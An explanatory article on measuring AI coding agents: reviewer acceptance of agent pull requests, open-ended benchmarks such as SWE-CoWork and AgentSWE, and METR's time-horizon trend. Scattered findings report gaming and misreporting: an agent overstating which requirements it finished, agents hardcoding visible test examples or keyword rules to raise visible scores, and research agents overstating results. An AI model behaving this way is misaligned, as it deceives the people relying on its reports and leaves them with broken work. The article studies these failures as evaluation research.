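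Rejections are not a reliable measure of quality either. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of the rejections that Qi and colleagues studied, and Devin closed some of its pull requests automatically, only because they had been inactive for a week. Maintainers may also lack the time to read what they receive. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the number of open pull requests in the data-processing project Apache DataFusion grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened 12 in under three hours.

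Some maintainers now reject changes because they look AI-generated. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually closed pull requests they considered "AI slop" within three days, for reasons ranging from code that wouldn't build to just a feeling that AI had written it. METR avoided much of this problem by paying its reviewers to read each change and not telling them whether AI had written it. Their decisions are therefore a better measure of the code itself, even though the reviewers never had to merge anything.

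### Would better prompts or a round of review close the gap?

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. The human changes in the baseline had already been through this process, so the study compared the agents' first drafts with finished work. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

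Prompting alone has had mixed results. In the August study, METR told the agent to run the project's formatting checks and test its work, yet three of the four passing changes had formatting or type errors and all four had too few tests. The agent used an early-2025 model in a basic scaffold, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But when Lu and colleagues gave every agent the project's rules for testing, formatting and style, Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scored only 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

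General rules can't cover every decision that matters to a maintainer. The instructions for the `LOG_WARNING()` task, for example, didn't mention multi-line warnings. A reviewer could have pointed out the problem in one sentence, and the agent could probably have fixed it in a minute. A round of review should therefore close more of the gap than a better prompt would. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of the merged ones needed human revision first.

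Feedback would probably help less when the agent has misunderstood the problem. METR's reviewers found core failures in code that passed the tests, and Lamb still sees many changes that are technically correct but solve the wrong problem or fix only a symptom. In those cases, the maintainer has to explain what the project needs, which may take longer than asking for better names or more documentation.

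Newer models may need less of this help. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close quickly. At that rate, closing it would take about 10 to 20 months. This assumes that acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as other abilities, which METR's data are too noisy to confirm.

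Until then, a round of review moves part of the work from the agent to a person. In the August study, METR estimated that making agents' changes mergeable, including those that failed the tests, would take an average of 42 minutes each, compared with 78 minutes for a maintainer to write the change. If those guesses are right, the agent saved a little under half the time. A team that merges an agent's code without reading it saves all 78 minutes, but then METR's one-attempt results are the relevant ones.

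## How do agents do on open-ended work?

The maintainers in METR's review judged solutions to problems that somebody had already described and solved. Developers also do work that nobody has defined yet, such as finding out what a customer needs or deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Researchers call such work open-ended, but they use the word for four different things.

In open-ended work, the request may leave out the requirements, so the agent has to find them in documents or ask people for them. The work may be long. The agent may have to meet every one of many requirements, with no partial credit. There may also be no fixed test for the result, so a person or a language model has to judge it.

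A task can have any of these properties without the others. Translating a large program into another programming language is a long task, but the old program defines what the new one has to do, and a computer can compare their outputs. Choosing the wording of an error message takes a minute, but no test can establish which wording is best. If agents do badly on open-ended tasks, it helps to know which property is responsible. For example, asking more questions would help an agent that lacks the requirements, but not one that has been given them and forgets half of them.

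### A new employee in a simulated company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) is a benchmark of 101 assignments, each in a different real software project. Each assignment starts with a handover text of about 200 words. The agent then has eight hours in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, a project board, documents, chat logs and records of earlier code changes. A language model plays the colleagues, each of whom has only some of the information the agent needs.

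*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the benchmark, reports that an assignment's requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent has to question these colleagues, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note on what it has finished. The reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines in 60 files, far more than those in the original SWE-bench.

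Hidden tests do the grading, and an assignment counts as complete only if all of them pass. These are the three best of the eleven models:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Some models rarely asked their colleagues for the requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages on average and obtained about 2% of the requirements that its colleagues held. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for that part of the work, but it still obtained only 64% of the requirements. One reason was that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never returned to the question.

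Opus 5.5 also failed to carry out requirements that it had learned. According to Cornelißen, 56% of the failed tests that researchers could link to a requirement concerned one that the agent already knew. Its final notes were unreliable too. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 (31%) failed their tests.

Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Their pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests each rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither agent completed any more assignments than before. Missing information therefore considerably reduced these agents' partial success, as it did in the experiments with shortened task descriptions, but it wasn't the only thing that kept them from finishing.

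### How 63% can turn into 8%

Much of the gap between 63% and 8% could come from the scoring rule. Suppose an assignment has *n* requirements, and an agent has the same chance *p* of meeting each one, independently of the others. Then:

**chance of completing the assignment = pⁿ**

With *p* = 63% and six requirements, the chance of meeting all six is 0.63⁶, or about 6%. An agent that meets most requirements would therefore complete very few tasks, even if no single requirement were especially difficult.

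This is only a rough model. A share of tests isn't the same as a share of requirements, since one requirement may have ten tests and another only one. Requirements also aren't independent. An agent that understands a project well will probably meet several of them together, so completion is more likely than the formula predicts.

The experiment with full requirements partly tests this formula. If *p* rises from 63% to 79%, the formula predicts a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 24%. But GPT-6 Astra still completed eight of the 101 assignments. So the scoring rule can explain why the completion rate is low, but not why it did not rise.

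Both would make sense if most assignments contained one requirement that the agent almost never meets, because learning about the others would raise its test score without helping it finish. That requirement may be hard to program, or its test may be too strict, since a test for one part of a 3,000-line change can easily depend on a detail that nobody stated. Reviewing the assignments in which GPT-6 Astra failed only one or two tests would help distinguish these explanations.

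Whether 63% or 8% is the better measure depends on what happens to the work next. A company can't release a billing system that applies only five of its six tax rules. But if a developer is going to finish the job, a solution with one missing part may be very useful, provided the developer knows which part is missing. The agent's own report is not a reliable way to find out.

### Workdays that agents do complete

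All-or-nothing scoring doesn't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) contains 56 simulated company environments, each covering a nine-hour workday. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has to do routine work and advance a cross-department project, parts of which only its colleagues can complete. New events during the day may change what is urgent. The agent solves a workday only if it meets every responsibility and breaks no rules.

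Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays, and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. These rates are far higher than any completion rate on SWE-CoWork, although both benchmarks involve a simulated company, scattered information, a full day's work and no partial credit.

Differences between the models explain at most some of this. Fable 5.2, which isn't one of the two leaders on SWE-CoWork, may be better at this kind of work than they are. But Gemini 4 Carbon completed more than half of the ORGWorld days, even though it scored slightly below both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. That suggests the type of work matters more than the model.

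An ORGWorld agent carries out company procedures, many of which it can look up in the handbook. A SWE-CoWork agent has to write thousands of lines of new code that work together, and GPT-6 Astra rarely managed that even when given every requirement. Each ORGWorld workday was also checked to make sure it could be solved. *CoworkerBench* (2026), another benchmark with simulated colleagues, reports that ORGWorld's colleagues follow written scripts, which may make them more predictable. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

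ORGWorld's other results are much lower, with 13 of the 18 models solving fewer than 20% of the workdays. All-or-nothing scoring can create such gaps from fairly small differences in reliability. Suppose a workday has 20 independent responsibilities. An agent that meets each of them 98.2% of the time completes about 70% of its days, while one that meets each 92.3% of the time completes about 20%. A difference of six points per responsibility becomes a difference of 50 points per day. (The number 20 is invented, but any long list of duties has a similar effect.)

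Agents can also struggle to find the right information when all of it is available. Benchmark builders usually prepare a tidy set of files for each task. *WorkWorlds* (2026) instead gave agents everything that an employee in the role could see, most of which existed before anyone chose the task. The agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria, compared with 76.7% in environments that experts had built around the task. This drop of about nine points is modest, so irrelevant material alone probably doesn't explain results like those on SWE-CoWork.

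### Building a product from a written request

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the customer states the requirements in writing, so the coding agent doesn't have to ask for them. The product is another AI agent, meaning a program that combines a language model with tools for one recurring job. Ten of the 25 tasks are to build such a program from scratch, for example one that translates scientific PDFs. Another ten are to add features to an existing product, and the last five are to improve a simple starter agent's score on a benchmark.

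For the building and editing tasks, the coding agent receives the requirements and two example cases. It can submit versions of its product and get feedback on how they do on the examples. Wang and colleagues then freeze the product and run it on six hidden cases, which include stated requirements that the examples don't cover. A language model grades the results from 0 to 100, with partial credit. For the optimization tasks, the score is instead how much of the gap between the starter's score and a perfect score the agent closes.

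| Model, in OpenAI's Codex | Building | Editing | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

These scores are low even though the requirements were available and partial solutions earned credit. The agents often built for the examples instead of the requirements. In eleven of the building runs, the product scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development, but these products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written directly into its code.

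DeepSeek V4 Pro did something similar on an optimization task. It wrote rules that matched keywords in a request and supplied prepared instructions for the kinds of request it had already seen. The rules raised the product's score by 59.4 points on the visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 points on the hidden ones.

Many products didn't work at all. Of the 270 hidden runs of newly built products that the researchers traced, 157 (58%) failed a basic check, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time. These failures were hard to predict from the code. When a language model reviewed it, products that later scored zero averaged 44.2 for code quality and the rest averaged 45.8, excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures. Maintainers who read code find faults that tests miss, but the language model's review missed faults that running the products revealed.

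The exact scores warrant caution. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the tasks, graded the building tasks and also competed, although it came third on the tasks it graded. The comparison includes no Claude or GPT-6 models. Results also varied widely when the researchers repeated a build under the same conditions. On one editing task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts. But the crash findings don't depend on a judge, and the drop from visible to hidden cases also appeared in the optimization tasks, which used the original benchmarks' grading.

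### Research that experts judge

A research question is open-ended in a stronger sense, because nobody knows in advance what a good answer will look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent received each question without the paper and had to write its own. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

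The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for experiments, and full access to the internet. One question concerned personas and the other TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. These are the authors' ratings:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
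| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. Without human help, the agents had done all the engineering, the part of the job closest to what coding benchmarks measure. They had also proposed research directions much like those of the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then gave up on the ideas and presented the weak negative results as findings.

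As instructed, the agents got reviews from AI tools, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. Over dozens of rounds, none of the AI reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to the text. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although each finished with time to spare and more than half of its model budget unspent.

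This resembles the failures in the two coding studies. In SWE-CoWork, agents often had information about a requirement and still didn't meet it. In eight of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ten editing runs in AgentSWE, the agent received feedback identifying an unmet requirement, but the finished product still violated it. In all three studies, giving the agent more information fixed only part of the problem.

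Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and scaffold probably doesn't explain the result. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. That could explain a slightly harsh rating, but hardly an overall score of 1 or 2 out of 6. However, the agents had six days for questions that had taken the original researchers months.

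Epoch AI removed the human judge and kept the open question. In its test, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents have to invent a method for training AI models. The standard of comparison is a recent method by human researchers that the agents haven't seen. It is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, and it lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents choose their own approach, but the grading is numerical:

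**score = improvement from the agent's method / improvement from the human method**

An agent's score is its improvement to a model's performance as a percentage of the improvement from the human method. If the human method raised performance by ten points and the agent's raised it by 1.5, the agent would score 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 15%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. The agents' reports also overstated their results.

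This test has a fixed measure of success, so the low scores can't come from a hostile reviewer or from disagreement about what counts as good research. But the test is demanding because Epoch AI compared the agents with a published human method, and most ideas that human researchers try don't work well enough to publish. An agent could therefore score 15% and still match a typical week of human research, though it couldn't yet replace the researchers who found the better method.

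### What such small studies can establish

The five main studies cover different parts of what people mean by open-ended work:

| Study | Tasks | Must the agent discover what is required? | Is partial success worth nothing? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork | 101 | Yes | Yes | Hidden tests |
| ORGWorld | 56 | Partly | Yes | Programs that check outcomes |
| AgentSWE | 25 | No | No | Mostly language models |
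| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | Yes | No | The original authors |
| Owen and Bye | 1 | Only the method | No | Measured improvement |

All of these studies are small, and someone who prefers ordinary coding benchmarks could fairly object to that. Even with ORGWorld's 56 workdays, Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments on SWE-CoWork, and the 95% interval for its completion rate runs from roughly 4% to 15%, so its lead of one assignment over Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. Two research papers are too few to estimate how often agents produce publishable work.

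Larger studies would be expensive, because each research project cost thousands of dollars and, according to Kirgis and colleagues, a thorough review takes an expert days. Contamination is also a problem. One of the two papers became public after the experiment. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, without fully solving it, but they already had information about the human method.

Judges also add uncertainty, because they can disagree about the same work, whereas a coding test gives the same result every time. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

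The studies also give little idea of how people would do. Few developers could join an unfamiliar company, question six colleagues and write 3,000 lines of correct code within eight hours. If an agent completes 8% of such assignments, a company can't hand it one and expect finished work, but the agent isn't necessarily worse than a person with the same deadline.

These objections are strongest against using open-ended studies to rank models or measure gains of a few points. They matter less when the difference is very large. An agent with a true completion rate of 60% would not get only 8 successes out of 101 by chance. The shared pattern of failures is also more convincing than any single score, because the studies used different tasks, judges and scaffolds.

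### Speed with a developer present

In everyday use, a developer usually works alongside the agent and can supply a missing requirement or reject a bad idea. In a trial published in July 2025, METR measured how much time this saves. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

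Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result describes early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code extremely well.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and this time they were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

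METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI would probably have saved a lot of time on those tasks. The trial had therefore developed a selection problem much like that of a coding benchmark, except that the missing tasks probably made AI look less useful. METR considered the data unreliable enough to change the design of its study.

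Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure something different from an agent's success rate. Let *T* be the time a developer needs without AI, *s* the share of that work that AI makes unnecessary, and *r* the time spent on writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. Then:

**time with AI = r + (1 − s) × T**

An agent saves time only if instructing it and finding its mistakes takes less time than a developer would need to do the part it gets right. Suppose a job would take a developer 40 hours, and an agent does 63% of it correctly, leaving about 15 hours of work. If instructing the agent and finding its mistakes takes ten hours, the whole job takes about 25 hours, a saving of 38%. If it takes 30 hours, the whole job takes about 45 hours, which is longer than the developer would have needed alone.

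The agent fails to complete the assignment in both cases, so an all-or-nothing benchmark scores both as zero. Conversely, an agent with a high resolve rate can slow a developer down if its few mistakes are hard to find. The value of *r* depends on how well the developer knows the code and how carefully they have to check it, which a benchmark that runs the agent alone can't measure.

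## Does the choice of tasks change how fast progress looks?

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or one point a month. In a later audit, it reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over an overlapping eight-month period, or about seven points a month. Someone who followed only SWE-bench Verified might have concluded that coding agents were close to their limit, even though they seemed to be improving very fast on SWE-bench Pro.

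### Why steady progress can look uneven

Success rates follow an S-shaped curve as agents improve. A small improvement barely raises the score of an agent that is far too weak for the tasks, or of one that already solves nearly all of them. The score rises fastest in between.

Suppose each of four models is one unit more able than the last. They take an easy benchmark, whose tasks have a difficulty of 0, and a hard one, whose tasks have a difficulty of 3. The formula from item response theory, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, gives these scores:

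| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Second | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Third | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Fourth | 4 | 98% | 73% |

On the easy benchmark, the gains shrink from 15 points to 7 and then 3, which looks like a slowdown. On the hard one, the gains grow from 15 points to 23 and then hold steady. The spread of difficulty matters too. If all the tasks are about equally hard, an agent that can do one can soon do most of them, so the score rises sharply. If difficulty varies widely, the score rises more slowly and steadily for the same progress.

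We can use odds, the number of successes per failure, to check how much of the real contrast the S-curve explains. In the formula, a unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every benchmark. But the odds rose from 3.0 to 4.2 on SWE-bench Verified, or about 6% a month, and from 0.3 to 4.1 on SWE-bench Pro, or about 38% a month. The S-curve alone therefore leaves most of the difference unexplained.

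Faulty tasks may explain much of the rest. If the 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the best agents went from solving 90% of the other 418 to 97%, and their odds of solving a task grew by 23% a month. On SWE-bench Pro, the cost limit may have held down the early scores. If, instead of 23.3%, the best score had started at the 42.7% that Claude Sonnet 4 reached in another set of results, the odds would have grown by 24% a month. Both corrections are rough, and agents passed some of the faulty tasks, but the two trends may have been much more alike than they appear from the scores.

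Faulty tests make progress look slower by raising low scores and lowering high ones. If they reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 20% of incorrect ones, a real gain of ten points appears as seven. Contamination can make progress look faster, because each new model may have been trained on more of the solutions than the last. Progress can also look faster when agents copy the fixes. Such copying led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

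The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified didn't last. By June 2026, about four months after OpenAI's report, Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0%. That is a gain of more than three points a month, in a range where gains should shrink if progress follows an S-curve. Scores rose this fast partly because newer models passed many of the faulty tasks.

### Measuring ability in hours

A percentage score is meaningful only for its own benchmark, which makes long-term progress hard to follow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different unit, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an agent completes half the time.

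METR collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is likely to contain a password, take a person about a second. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

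METR assumes that an agent's success rate falls along an S-curve as tasks get longer:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))**

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The term log₂(*h* / *t*) is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon. When the two lengths are equal, this term is zero and the agent's chance of success is 50%.

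For an agent with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.6, roughly the average in METR's data, the formula gives:

| Task length | Doublings to reach the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −2 | 23% |

METR estimates *h* and *β* by finding the values that best fit an agent's actual results. If a model released a year later succeeded on 77% of the one-hour tasks and 50% of the four-hour tasks, its horizon would be four hours. Going from one hour to four in 12 months is two doublings, or a doubling time of six months.

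A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate.

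### Twice the speed on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using the time estimates from OpenAI's reviewers. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Four of the six models show how the two sets of tasks differ:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
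| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and almost six times on SWE-bench Verified.

The paper's explanation is that the reviewers underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. METR assumed that tasks in the "under 15 minutes" band take 3.9 minutes, but its contractors averaged 32.9 minutes on the four they fixed. They averaged 131.6 minutes on the two they fixed from the one-to-four-hour band, close to the assumed 120. A weak model solves mainly the easiest tasks, so the low estimates shrink its time horizon by a large factor but hardly change a strong model's.

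The length of tasks an agent can do rises from 3.9 to 120 minutes by the reviewers' estimates when it advances from the shortest band to the one-to-four-hour band, which is five doublings. The same advance is only two doublings by the contractors' times, from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes. That would more than account for the difference in doubling times, though it relies on only six tasks. Contamination may also have helped the newer models on SWE-bench Verified, but that can't be tested with these timings.

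Errors in the human times change the doubling time only if the proportional error differs between short and long tasks. If all the human times were half what they should be, every horizon would be half as long, but the horizons would double just as often.

### Messier tasks and unfamiliar code

METR's tasks are self-contained and graded automatically. Kwa and colleagues tested whether progress was slower on more realistic work by checking their longer tasks for 16 "messy" features, such as limited resources, a changing environment or the possibility of an irreversible mistake. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length.

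The trend looked similar for messy and tidy tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is evidence against the idea that agents improved only on tidy tasks, but the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Equal gains in points also may not mean equal gains in ability when the two groups start at different places on the S-curve.

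METR also tested three models on real issues from one of its own repositories. The staff who maintained the code fixed most of the issues in 5 to 20 minutes, while outside contractors took 69 to 113 minutes for the ones they attempted, or 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed at it in about 30 attempts.

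The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. This difference matters a great deal to a company deciding which jobs to give an agent. It would also change the apparent speed of progress if the maintainers' advantage were larger or smaller on longer tasks.

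Suppose a model's horizon grows from one hour to four hours of contractor time. If maintainers are always ten times faster than contractors, the horizon grows from 6 to 24 minutes of maintainer time, which is still two doublings. But if maintainers are 16 times faster on the one-hour task and only four times faster on the four-hour task, it grows from about 4 minutes to an hour, which is four doublings. In METR's small sample, maintainers were 14 to 19 times faster on three five-minute issues and about 5.5 times faster on a 20-minute one, where the contractor's solution wasn't good enough to merge. Four issues are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest progress could look faster when measured in maintainer time.

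### Beyond software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine other benchmarks, mostly using published scores. In competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more and doubled every two to six months. For tasks that require operating a computer visually, by clicking buttons and filling in forms, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

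None of these areas showed an end to exponential growth. But people had chosen these benchmarks partly because they were cheap to run and grade, which also makes it easier to train models on similar tasks. METR notes that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. Self-driving, the only area with data from real use instead of a benchmark, progressed the slowest. Driving differs from programming in so many ways that this single case can't show how much benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress.

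Many of the estimates are also rough, because METR has to assume that success falls with task length at the usual rate (*β* = 0.6) when only a model's overall score is public. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with more detailed results, success fell more steeply than this, and the assumed value made progress look too fast.

Some kinds of task have no meaningful time horizon. In one test of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, mainly because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether o1 could do it.

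### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and correcting 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results:

| Measure | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
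| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Older models did worse on the new suite than on the old one and newer models did better, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the horizon grew about 4.6-fold a year on the old tasks and 6.9-fold on the new ones. METR attributes most of the changes in individual models' horizons to the tasks and random variation, and a smaller part to new testing software. The new doubling time falls within the old one's wide margin of error, but the suites share many tasks, so METR thinks the difference in trend is probably real. It says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

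The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. This soon became a problem. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten 16-hour tasks, and METR has to infer a model's horizon from its results on them. With a *β* of 0.6, the estimates would be:

- 43 hours if the model solves seven,
- 79 hours if it solves eight, and
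- 202 hours if it solves nine.

One more or one fewer success can therefore change the estimate by a factor of two or more. METR's actual method uses all the tasks and also estimates *β*, but it has the same problem when a model rarely fails.

In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by METR's Ajeya Cotra, warns against taking the figure literally because the suite had few very long tasks and often relied on guesses about how long tasks would take people. According to Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the estimate was noisy. Since May 2026, METR has labeled all measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

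Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models fail few of the tasks. METR (2026) found that correcting an error in its curve fitting lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Broken tasks matter more too, especially when horizons are measured at a high success rate. METR (2026) points out that if 2% of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured horizon for 99% success would be zero.

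Time horizons may be an uneven scale of ability, even when they are measured accurately. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI models barely increased between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and 2025, so their rapid doublings in that period may have required relatively little improvement, while each doubling since then has required more.

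METR's next revision of the suite, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

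### Which conclusions survive a change of tasks

The most robust finding is that progress on tasks a computer can check has been rapid and exponential. This pattern appears in METR's three suites, SWE-bench Verified and several other fields. The exact rate is less certain, because doubling times for recent software tasks range from about 70 to 165 days depending on the tasks and models included.

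Any particular model's measured horizon is less reliable than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical by as much as individual testers differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. If it had, their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is.

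Claims that progress has recently accelerated need more caution. Epoch AI found clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check. Only a few models and a few long tasks determine the newest part of the trend. The essay *How to game the METR plot* criticizes how much METR's 14 tasks of one to four hours dominated discussion of AI in 2025.

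Nobody has established a comparable trend for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. METR did see some progress on this work, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But such ratings can't be converted into a doubling time. The slower rise in maintainer acceptance that METR found in its code review study is also too uncertain to establish a trend.

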